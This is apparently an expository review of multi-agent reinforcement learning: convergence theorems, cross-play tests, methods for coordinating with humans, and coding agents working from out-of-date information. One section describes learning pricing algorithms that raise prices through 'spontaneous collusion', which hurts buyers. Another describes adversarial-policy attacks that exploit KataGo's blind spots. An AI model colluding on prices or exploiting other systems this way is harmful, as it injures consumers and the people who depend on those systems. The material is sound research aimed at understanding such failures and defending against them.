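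If both robots start in the short corridor and break ties in the same way, they end up taking it together on every third trip. Each robot records the other taking the short corridor about one time in three, which is the frequency in the random equilibrium, so the theorem holds. But their trips take 10, 6 and 6 minutes, an average of 7.3, while two robots that each chose the short corridor at random with probability 1/3 would average 6. Each robot's forecast of 1/3 matches the other's long-run frequency but is badly wrong on any given day, because whenever one robot takes the short corridor, the other is certain to be there too.

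Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, also note that an outside observer may see average play approach an equilibrium even though the players never learn to predict each other. Their main result is that in some games, no learning rule enables perfectly rational players to learn to predict each other.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails once a day. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize, and if they differ, A buys B one. The prize is an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the combination shown. Each player knows how much it likes each prize but not how much the other player does.

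Suppose first that the players care only about today's prize, and that both predict well. They cannot both be certain to show a particular side, because one of them would then want to switch. So at least one, say B, must be choosing at random. A perfectly rational player randomises only if, given its forecast, both sides are worth exactly the same to it. By any given day only finitely many histories are possible, so B could hold only finitely many forecasts. B's tastes come from a continuous range, so the chance that they make the two sides exactly equal in value under any of those forecasts is zero. At least one player's forecast is therefore poor that day. Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn equilibria in which players randomise.

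Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. It needs several premises:

- Each player maximises its expected discounted payoff exactly, given its forecasts.
- Chance fixes the payoffs once, before play begins, by adding a random amount from a continuous range to the payoffs of a known game. Each player then knows only its own.
- The players repeat the game forever and see every action, and they have no other source of information about each other.
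- "Learning to predict" means that the average squared error of next-day forecasts goes to zero.

In a class of such games, some player will, with probability one, never learn to predict, whatever the players' initial beliefs. Foster and Young say in the published abstract that forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities a positive fraction of the time, so the errors are not just rare lapses.

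The most doubtful premise is that players are exactly rational. The argument from exact balance would not apply to a player that randomised whenever two actions were *nearly* equal in value. The premise that the payoffs are private also matters. In ordinary matching pennies for a dollar, both players know the payoffs and therefore the unique equilibrium, so each can correctly forecast that the other will choose at random.

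Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use. Foster and Young describe Nachbar's objection that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each of two players believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. Each player's best response is nearly always to show one particular side with certainty, and to switch sides as its estimate changes. Neither player is then tossing a coin, so both started with beliefs that ruled out the other's actual strategy.

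### Convergence when payoffs are private

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no adjustment rule of a broad kind can guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium. Agents might still reach one without forecasting each other, for example by adjusting their policies until nobody gains from further change. The proof requires no assumptions about rationality, so it covers both clever and foolish rules of this kind.

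Their main premise is that the rule is *uncoupled*, meaning that a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural condition for most learning agents, and it gives them more information than an independent learner has. Another premise is that strategies change smoothly in continuous time, at a rate that depends only on the current strategies. The last is that the same rule must succeed in every game in a family of similar games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium. To succeed, play must converge to the equilibrium from every starting point, and the equilibrium must be stable in a standard technical sense.

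One of their proofs uses a game of Jordan's with three players in a ring. Each player chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, the only equilibrium has the first player choosing its first action with a probability y slightly different from 1/2, while the other two players stay at 1/2.

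A rule that converges must keep the first player at rest in the new equilibrium. But the first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot use the third player's payoffs to tell the games apart. So the first player must also stay at y in the original game, where it should move back to 1/2. The same is true of the other two players, so no player's rule corrects that player's own deviation when the others are at 1/2.

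The three self-correction terms on the diagonal of the system's matrix of derivatives are all zero. Their sum, which equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, is therefore zero. It would have to be negative for the equilibrium to be stable, so the rule cannot converge as required.

The theorem shows that no single rule works for every game in such a family, but it allows rules that work for special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. In a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs reveal the other player's, which removes the obstacle.

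Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. The coin tosses that separated the two robots are a small example of random search succeeding where a fixed rule cycles. The result covers only whether players eventually reach equilibrium, which could take a very long time in a large game.

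Failing to converge matters for the reliability of knowledge because outside equilibrium at least one agent could do better by changing its policy. If it does, the other agents' estimates may go out of date again. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not quantify the resulting losses, and agents could circle an equilibrium forever yet lose little.

### What low regret promises

A more modest aim is to keep regret low, which an agent can do without predicting the other agents or settling on a fixed policy. In the corridor's two-trip cycle, a robot's regret is 2 minutes a trip, because the best single policy in hindsight was to take the long corridor every time. Under fictitious play, its regret is 1.3 minutes a trip.

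*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) reviews the positive results for games with a single state. Several efficient algorithms keep regret over T rounds to order √T, even if the other players choose their actions to increase it. So over 10,000 trips, a robot's average time would exceed that of the best fixed route by about 0.06 minutes, ignoring constant factors. The robot would average about 6 minutes or less against any second robot.

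If every agent uses such an algorithm, their average joint behaviour also approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it allows agents' choices to be correlated. For example, a daily coin toss could assign the robots to different corridors, giving each an average of 5 minutes.

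The guarantee covers only the average across rounds. A robot with low regret can still miss deadlines, make poor forecasts and keep changing its policy forever.

Regret also treats the other agents' past actions as fixed, which can be misleading when those agents respond. In the earlier example, a second robot always copies the route the first one took the day before. If the first robot always takes the long corridor, the second does too, and the short corridor stays empty. In hindsight the short corridor would have taken 4 minutes, so the first robot appears to have lost 2 minutes a trip. But if it had used the short corridor every day, the second robot would have followed and each trip would have taken 10 minutes. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent knows what its own actions cause.

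### Tasks with more than one state

In a Markov game, the agents' actions also change the situation they face next. Foster and colleagues asked whether efficient low-regret learning is possible in these games. Earlier work had shown that it is intractable against arbitrary opponents, so they asked only for an algorithm that works when all the agents run it independently. They measured regret against policies that can use the whole history of an episode, since the best response to a changing partner often depends on what has happened so far.

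They prove three negative results, each about algorithms where the agents randomise independently and every agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

| Players | Policies the agents may use | Is the game known? | Assumption | What the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Based on the current state | Yes | PPAD problems are hard | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| 3 | Based on the full history | Yes | A slightly stronger version | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
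| m | Based on the full history | No | None | Any algorithm that needs fewer than exponentially many queries, as m grows |

PPAD is a class of computational problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve every problem in this class in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

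The proof for two players turns a low-regret algorithm into a method for finding Nash equilibria. It repeats an arbitrary one-shot game many times within each episode, and the algorithm produces a list of policy pairs, one for each episode. An agent could deviate by watching the first few rounds of an episode, estimating how its partner is playing, and then playing the best response for the remaining rounds. If regret is low, this deviation must gain little. Somewhere in the list, the two players must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and a search through the list would find it. An efficient low-regret algorithm would thus solve a problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution.

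These theorems hold even if the agents can communicate while they learn, and even if a central computer that knows everything chooses all the policies, as long as each agent's randomness is independent. This independence is essential because some known algorithms efficiently compute a coarse correlated equilibrium when the agents share a source of random numbers.

Foster and colleagues leave open the two-player case with history-based policies. They also report that Erez and colleagues (2022) found an algorithm with low regret against the narrower class of policies that look only at the current state. Like other hardness theorems, those of Foster and colleagues concern the worst games of their kind, so independent learning may still do well in many practical tasks. But they rule out an efficient algorithm that a designer could give to every agent with a guarantee of low regret in any Markov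 game.

### Pricing algorithms that profit from their errors

In the corridor, a stale entry could keep both robots on the long route, slowing both down. The same kind of error can also raise the income of the agents that make it. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found this by analyzing and simulating independent learning algorithms, including some that set prices for sellers.

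The simplest market has two sellers with no costs, who each charge either 0.5 or 2. Buyers purchase a total of 3 minus the lower price. They buy everything from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

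Each seller runs a Q-learning algorithm that uses only that seller's own profit and usually updates only its estimate for the price just charged. Suppose both are charging 2. A seller that occasionally tries the low price earns 1.25, so its estimate for that price rises until one seller switches to it. The other seller then earns nothing at the high price and soon follows. Both now earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall. They seldom charge the high price, so their estimates for it stay close to 1, the profit each earned when both prices were high. Soon the high price looks better to both sellers, and they return to it at about the same time.

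During the price war, each seller's estimate of the profit from the high price is badly out of date. A seller that raised its price alone would earn nothing. But both sellers make the same error at the same time, so they return to high prices together and both gain. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The algorithms explore independently and exchange no messages, but their estimates become statistically linked because each seller's profit depends on both prices.

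The error reduces buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, from 3.125 when both prices are low to 0.5 when both are high. The sellers' combined profit rises by 0.75, so buyers lose three and a half times as much as the sellers gain.

Banchio and Mantegazza studied the mechanism in more detail in an investment game with the same structure. Two algorithms each have two dollars, which they can keep or put in a pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always earns an algorithm more. They ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds each for each of 11 values of g, and the algorithms chose at random 10% of the time. The algorithms learned to keep their money only when g was low. When g was high, they mostly invested, with short, irregular spells of keeping their money.

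The analysis approximates learning as a continuous process and assumes that both players start with the same estimates. It gives a threshold for the exploration rate, 1 − √((2 − g)/g), above which cooperation cannot last. At g = 1.8 the threshold is two thirds, far more exploration than designers normally use. At g = 1.1 it is just under 10%. The exact proof depends on the players starting with the same estimates, but the simulations show similar cycles after random exploration has made their estimates differ.

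More accurate estimates remove the effect. If a seller also calculates what the price it didn't choose would have earned in each round, and updates both estimates at the same speed, its estimate for the high price falls towards zero during a price war and the sellers stay at the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms with equal update speeds learn the dominant action, if there is one and their opponents keep trying every action. Earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), with 100 possible prices, agree with this. Prices were above the competitive level when the algorithms updated only the estimate for the chosen price, and competitive when they updated the estimates for all prices.

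So correcting the sellers' knowledge would lower their profits and help their customers. An engineer who judged these algorithms only by income would find nothing wrong with them.

Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Calvano and colleagues (2020) use the word only when firms keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing deviation. These Q-learning algorithms can't do that because they have no memory of past play, so by that definition their high prices are a mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza reply that the mistake is systematic and gives sellers an incentive to keep prices high, which they think is enough to call it collusion. Buyers pay the same prices either way, but the choice of remedy may depend on the cause. Better feedback corrects stale estimates, but an algorithm that punishes price cuts might use the same feedback to detect them.

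The effect is less consistent in a more complicated market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that learned which of three search keywords to bid on, with eight possible combinations and values that changed at random every round. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 runs, the advertisers instead learned to avoid each other's most valuable keyword, which raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. The seller of the advertising space earned less, because a lone bidder pays only the reserve price of 1 per click, compared with an average of 1.33 when both bid. In the other 32 runs, the same algorithms with different random starts learned to compete. Only field data can show how often algorithms in real markets learn to avoid each other's keywords or to compete.

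## Experiments that give a trained agent new partners or opponents

The agents in the following experiments are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to route network traffic, cook in a video game or play Go. Researchers tested them by adding a second learner, swapping an agent's partner after training, or training an opponent to beat a fixed policy.

### Adding a second learner

Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, simulated a computer network of 11 routers in which one user requests data from one source. Each learning router chooses which of two neighbours to pass requests to. Its reward is minus the average time until the data comes back, with a penalty of 4 seconds for every packet that has to be resent.

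In one experiment, only router N3 learned, choosing between N6 and N9 as its next hop, while every other router already used its best next hop. In another, N9 learned at the same time. N3 converged faster when it learned alone, and its reward was higher and fluctuated less. The study shows the difference in a graph but doesn't give numbers.

Tayeen and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity, since each router kept changing its policy in response to the other. That is plausible, but N9 always used the best next hop when it wasn't learning and sometimes chose a worse one when it was. Those worse choices would slow N3's traffic even if N3 had exact information about what N9 was doing. Separating the effect of N9's changing policy from the effect of its worse choices would require a third condition, in which N9 made the same proportion of bad choices but never changed its policy.

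A simple rule that keeps to the route with the shortest delay until that route fails achieved 10% to 36% better throughput than learners in four routers. We can't be sure that non-stationarity caused the whole gap, because the routers had other problems. An ideal round trip from N3 takes about 50 milliseconds, but more than half of the measured delays exceeded 300 milliseconds, so a router often had to make its next decision before it knew the result of the last one. A router also couldn't see whether its two routes shared a link further on.

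### Swapping the partner

A cleaner test stops all learning after training and changes only the partner. Researchers train the same algorithm several times, changing only the seed, which determines the computer's random draws. Each run produces a pair of policies. They then pair player 1's policy from each run with player 2's policy from every run and record each pair's average reward in a square table. The diagonal cells show the rewards of pairs that trained together, and their mean is the *self-play* score. The mean of the other cells is the *cross-play* score.

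proportional loss = (self-play score − cross-play score) / self-play score

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced this table as the joint-policy correlation matrix in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used it to test independent learners in three grid games, with 100 episodes for each cell of the table. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other player twice with a light beam. In gathering, players collect apples. In pathfind, both players score when both reach their destinations.

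| Game and map | Self-play | Cross-play | Reported loss | Reported loss after training with varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

(The small3 losses don't match the printed scores, which imply 60.7% for the independent learners and 13.1% after varied training.)

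Across each row of the matrix, the rules and the player's own policy stayed the same, and the new partners came from the same algorithm under the same conditions. The loss must therefore come from how the policies fit together. It was larger on the bigger maps, where players see less of what is going on. It almost vanished in gathering and pathfind, presumably because a player there can do well whatever the other does. The scores add up both players' points, so the laser tag results show that the pair made fewer hits but not which player did worse.

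A person is harder to work with than another copy of the same algorithm. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

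Researchers recorded people playing together, split the recordings in two, and trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a new person during testing. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with the stand-in. The paper reports the scores only in graphs.

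Part of that drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than a trained agent. To estimate this part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. It scored below what the self-play agents scored with each other, but well above what they scored with the stand-in. Similarly, in the corridor example, relearning could recover only 1 of the 3 minutes the robot lost.

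In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

In a further study, 60 people each played with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The difference was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. It also depended somewhat on the exclusion of 41 games, most of them games in which the person wasn't trying to cook. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

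### Missing experience or clashing habits

A low cross-play score can mean that two agents have learned incompatible habits, or that the new partner leads an agent into situations it has never seen and hasn't learned to handle. Carroll and colleagues raised the second possibility but thought it unlikely to be the main cause. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OvercookedV2* and found that it explained most of the drop in score.

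A small game shows how this can happen. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob can therefore always name the animal from the lit bulb's number, whichever button Alice presses. But a Bob trained in self-play sees only the buttons his own partner favours, and he fails with a partner who uses others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

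Gessler and colleagues gave the Overcooked agents similar experience by having them practise in situations that unfamiliar partners had produced, but always alongside their usual partners. They paired the policies, recorded every tenth situation that came up, and started further self-play from those situations. They repeated this ten times during training.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss | Self-play, added situations | Cross-play, added situations | Loss |
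|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 1% | 259 | 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0% | 277 | 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 55% | 269 | 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 31% | 200 | 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 64% | 184 | 140 | 24% |

The paper describes the gap as nearly closed in every kitchen. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents still lost about a quarter of their score. But cross-play scores more than doubled in both, and no pairs failed completely any more.

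Much of the original loss therefore came from a lack of practice in certain situations, not from out-of-date knowledge. An agent that has never seen a plate on a particular counter has no correct belief about that situation to go out of date. The robot that never practised reversing out of a corridor has the same problem. More practice can fix it even if the agent learns nothing about its new partner.

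Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which more practice of this kind would not be enough. Only one cook can see the recipe, so it has to tell the other. In one type, that cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to both. In another, the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct and can use this feedback to agree on signals as they play. In a third, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other uses. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for a simple kitchen of each type.

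| Training method | Recipe button | Delivery feedback | Inference from ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Added situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Agents trained in self-play to make soup together invented codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. These codes meant nothing to new partners, and some pairs repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. Other-Play discourages such arbitrary codes by randomly swapping equivalent ingredients during training, while Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a range of partners.

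The gap alone is a poor measure of success. Fictitious Co-Play has the smallest gap in every column of the table, but partly because its agents cook badly even with familiar partners. Where cooks must agree on signals through feedback, no fixed code will work with every partner, so an agent has to adapt during the game, which none of these methods taught well.

### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

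To look for the worst case, researchers freeze one agent's policy and train another agent to beat it. This is called an *adversarial policy* attack, and it differs from cross-play, where the partners aren't trying to make the agent fail. Gleave and colleagues did this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

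The runner fell over because the blocker's strange posture put unfamiliar numbers into the runner's network. The runner's path was usually clear, so this wasn't a case of blocked knowledge. A runner that couldn't see the blocker's position resisted the attack much better but did worse against normal blockers.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger agent, KataGo, an open-source program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing itself. One part of its network suggests moves and another estimates its chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't inspect or change its weights.

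The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. After a simple restriction on passing was added, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the version without the passing rule. At ten million visits it still won 72%, though over only 50 games.

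The adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's worst-case chance of winning at that setting is at most about 3%. Yet KataGo beats human professionals, while amateurs can beat the adversary. A program's record against strong opponents is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent that has learned its weaknesses.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Because the estimate didn't reflect the danger until then, a simple belief-action gap can't explain the losses. The estimate may even have been right for the opponents in KataGo's training, since a copy of KataGo would have had the same blind spot and so would seldom have captured the ring. If so, KataGo's belief became wrong because the opponent changed, as happened with the robot's estimate for the short corridor.

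People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The trained adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Whether better defences hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a variant of the old attack.

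In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. They used newer versions of KataGo that had trained on many more such positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo then learned to resist it, playing 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. They then trained new adversaries against each defended version.

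| Defended program | KataGo's search, in visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows report results for different adversaries. The 91% result came from an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gave up two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but that doesn't demonstrate a belief-action gap, because the network may not use the input when it estimates the position.

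With enough search, the program that had been through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with. The adversary that then won 81% of its games against the program was trained with under 5% of the computation used to train the program. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, this adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched with 4,096 visits. Search was therefore a good defence against this attack, but a weaker one against the adversary in the table's last row.

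Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. *Beyond the Board* reports that ring attacks beat that program too. The researchers conclude that the network type isn't the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots.

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a defended program, and they thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks computationally impractical. Even so, the results show that resisting every known opponent is weak evidence that a program will resist a new one. The newest KataGo version tested dates from May 2024, so it's unclear how well later versions would resist these attacks.

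### Why independent learners do well in StarCraft

Agents that ignore each other's learning do surprisingly well on some cooperative tasks. A popular test, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, pits a team of units against one controlled by the game's own program. Each unit has its own view of the battlefield and chooses its own actions. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that such independent learners performed as well as or better than leading methods that learn a joint value for the whole team.

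Their learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The researchers suggested that this made the agents more robust to non-stationarity. Slow change gives each agent time to keep up, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss. If an update changed each action's probability by at most 5% of its previous value, the total variation distance d would be at most 0.025. With a discount factor of 0.99, Lobel and Parr's proven ceiling on the loss would still allow a fixed policy to lose 72% of the largest possible value. Slow change helps most where a partner's unexpected action does little lasting damage.

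The tasks may also require less attention to partners than they seem to. Gessler and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ellis and colleagues that games with no randomness in the starting position or the rules always have a best joint policy in which each agent can act without watching anyone, knowing only who it is and what time step it is. The original StarCraft tasks had little randomness, which was one reason researchers built a more varied version, SMACv2. The enemy's program doesn't learn, so all the non-stationarity comes from teammates, who share the same reward.

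These successes are consistent with the convergence theorems, which show only that independent learners lose the guarantee of convergence. They are also consistent with the cross-play results, because each StarCraft team consisted of agents that had trained together. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit, agents scored 163 with the partner they had trained with and 59 with strangers, so testing them only with that partner would not have revealed the problem.

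### Using extra information during training

One common remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a central program receives every agent's observations and actions, learns the value of their joint actions, and uses these values to improve each agent's policy. After training, each agent acts without this program, using only its own observations.

In the hospital, the values for each combination of routes would stay correct as the robots' policies changed, giving each robot a steadier signal to learn from. QMIX, a well-known method, learns a value for each agent and combines them into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises. Each agent can then pick its best action without consulting the others.

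At test time these agents need no information about each other, as long as their partners behave as they did at the end of training. The method does not prepare them for new partners. QMIX scored well on the StarCraft tasks, but those scores are weak evidence that central training was necessary, because independent learners matched such methods there. Tayeen and colleagues also consider central training impractical for large computer networks, where routers would have to share too much data.

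Agents that store past experience can instead correct for its age. Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2017. One labels each record with how far training had got and how much the agents were exploring, so that the network can learn how results depended on the partners' stage of learning. The other gives a record more or less weight according to how likely the partners would be to take the same actions now:

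weight = probability of the partner's action now / its probability when the record was made

Suppose the second robot used to take the short corridor 10% of the time and now takes it 50% of the time. The first robot should multiply the weight of each old meeting by 5 and that of each trip without a meeting by 0.56. Its old records then give the correct average of 7 minutes. But if the second robot had never used the corridor before, there would be no meetings to reweight, which is why experience from solo practice can't be corrected this way.

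Both methods improved learning in a StarCraft combat task. Weighting requires the partners' action probabilities during training. Neither method needs information about partners at test time, when an agent trained with labels keeps the last label from training. In the packet-forwarding study, Tayeen and colleagues used stored experience without either correction. This reduced the swings in N3's reward, but the reward didn't rise as training went on.

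### Predicting partners and training with many of them

An agent can also learn to predict what others will do and respond to the prediction. One such agent, built by He and colleagues in 2016, fed observations of its opponent into a Q-learning network and did better than ordinary versions of the network at simulated football and a quiz game. Unlike the previous remedies, this one needs observations of the other agents at test time. Lin and colleagues point out that if the other agent is still learning, these observations may come from several policies. The other agent may also be predicting the first one, so each has to guess what the other expects.

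A poor prediction of a partner's behavior can be worse than no prediction. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program in a cooking game with a simulated human partner built from half of their recordings of human play. The program did well when it had an exact model of this partner. When it was given a model built from the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. This happened partly because both always took their single most likely action, and so kept repeating the same moves.

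An agent trained with varied partners needs less information at test time. It doesn't have to identify its partner, but the partner has to resemble some of those it met in training. Lanctot and colleagues built a set of policies in ten levels, starting with random play. At each level, an agent learned to respond to a mixture of the others' policies from lower levels. This produced the much smaller laser tag losses in the last column of their results.

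Training an agent to work with many partners can make it worse with the ones it actually meets. In pathfind, agents already scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play before this training. After it, the self-play score fell from 108.73 to 90.15 and the cross-play score from 106.32 to 91.49.

The choice of partners matters more than their number. Carroll and colleagues also trained agents in a small population of three, but these did no better with people than the self-play agents, probably because all three learned similar habits. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes two later methods that aim for more variety. Fictitious Co-Play keeps copies of its partners from different stages of training, so they include beginners as well as experts. CoMeDi searches for partners that score badly with one another, while preventing them from sabotaging the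 game. The paper's own method trains a model to generate new partners, and this model can also learn from a small amount of human play.

Simulated people can still be too narrow a test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared models of human players with the people in Carroll and colleagues' recordings, measuring what share of the cooking and delivering each player did. It found that the models didn't cover the full range of human behaviour, so an agent could do well with all of them and still fail with a real person.

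For that reason, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tested its agents with 40 people in two of the most complex kitchens. Each person played one round with each of six agents, in random order. All the agents therefore had the same human partners, and the random order spread the effects of practice evenly among them. But a single round with each agent can't show whether the partnership would improve or break down as the person's habits changed.

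### Giving an agent the other's policy

The most direct remedy is to show an agent the policy it has to respond to. This is hard when the policy is a neural network, because it may consist of millions of numbers that another network can't easily interpret. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues reported experiments with policies written as computer programs. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read one agent's program and wrote a program for the other agent to use in response. It then revised that program using error messages and the results of trial games. The model rewrote the two agents' programs in turn.

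The method quickly found the best result in three small coordination games. In a version of the climbing game, both agents earned 11, whereas the independent learners in the earlier example stopped at 7. But the language model's prompt described the game, while independent learners have to discover the rewards by trial and error.

The result is also hard to attribute to better responses alone, because agents that started with b or c and took turns responding exactly would never reach 11, as in the earlier example. Either one of the agents played a from the start, or the language model chose a because it identified the best joint outcome.

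The method was less reliable in a grid game where two agents must collect food together. Some trial games came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages. The procedure returned the programs from the 16th step because they had scored best.

This approach needs the other agents' complete, current programs, which is more information about them than any of the other approaches need. That is realistic if one organisation runs all the agents, or if they have no reason to hide anything. The finished program is a response to one particular version of its partner's program, and it doesn't read the partner's code as it plays. If the partner's program changes afterwards, the finished program can go out of date like any other fixed policy until the language model rewrites it.

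## Experiments in which another agent's change makes information out of date

In software teams, one person's change often makes another person's code out of date. Coding agents, which are language models that read, run and edit programs, have the same problem. They rely on many specific facts about a project, such as the name of a function or the inputs it takes. An agent can look these facts up again at any time, unlike habits stored in a neural network. But it will do so only if it suspects that a fact has changed or checks routinely.

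### Recovering from a missed update

Suppose an agent starts a task, and a colleague changes the project before the agent has finished. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, call the agent *out of sync* if any one of three conditions holds:

- The agent doesn't know about the update.
- What the agent believes about the project differs from its true state.
- Work that relies on the agent's belief fails to achieve what the agent intended.

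The definition is broad because any one condition is enough. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in a file that the agent never opens, the agent is out of sync, even though the correction doesn't affect its work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a less trivial case, in which a main agent gave parts of a job to several sub-agents. One sub-agent replaced two shared files with a differently organised version, which made the main agent's understanding of the work wrong. The finished program still passed its official test, but combining the parts took extra work. The third condition can also hold without any update, since a belief may have been wrong from the start.

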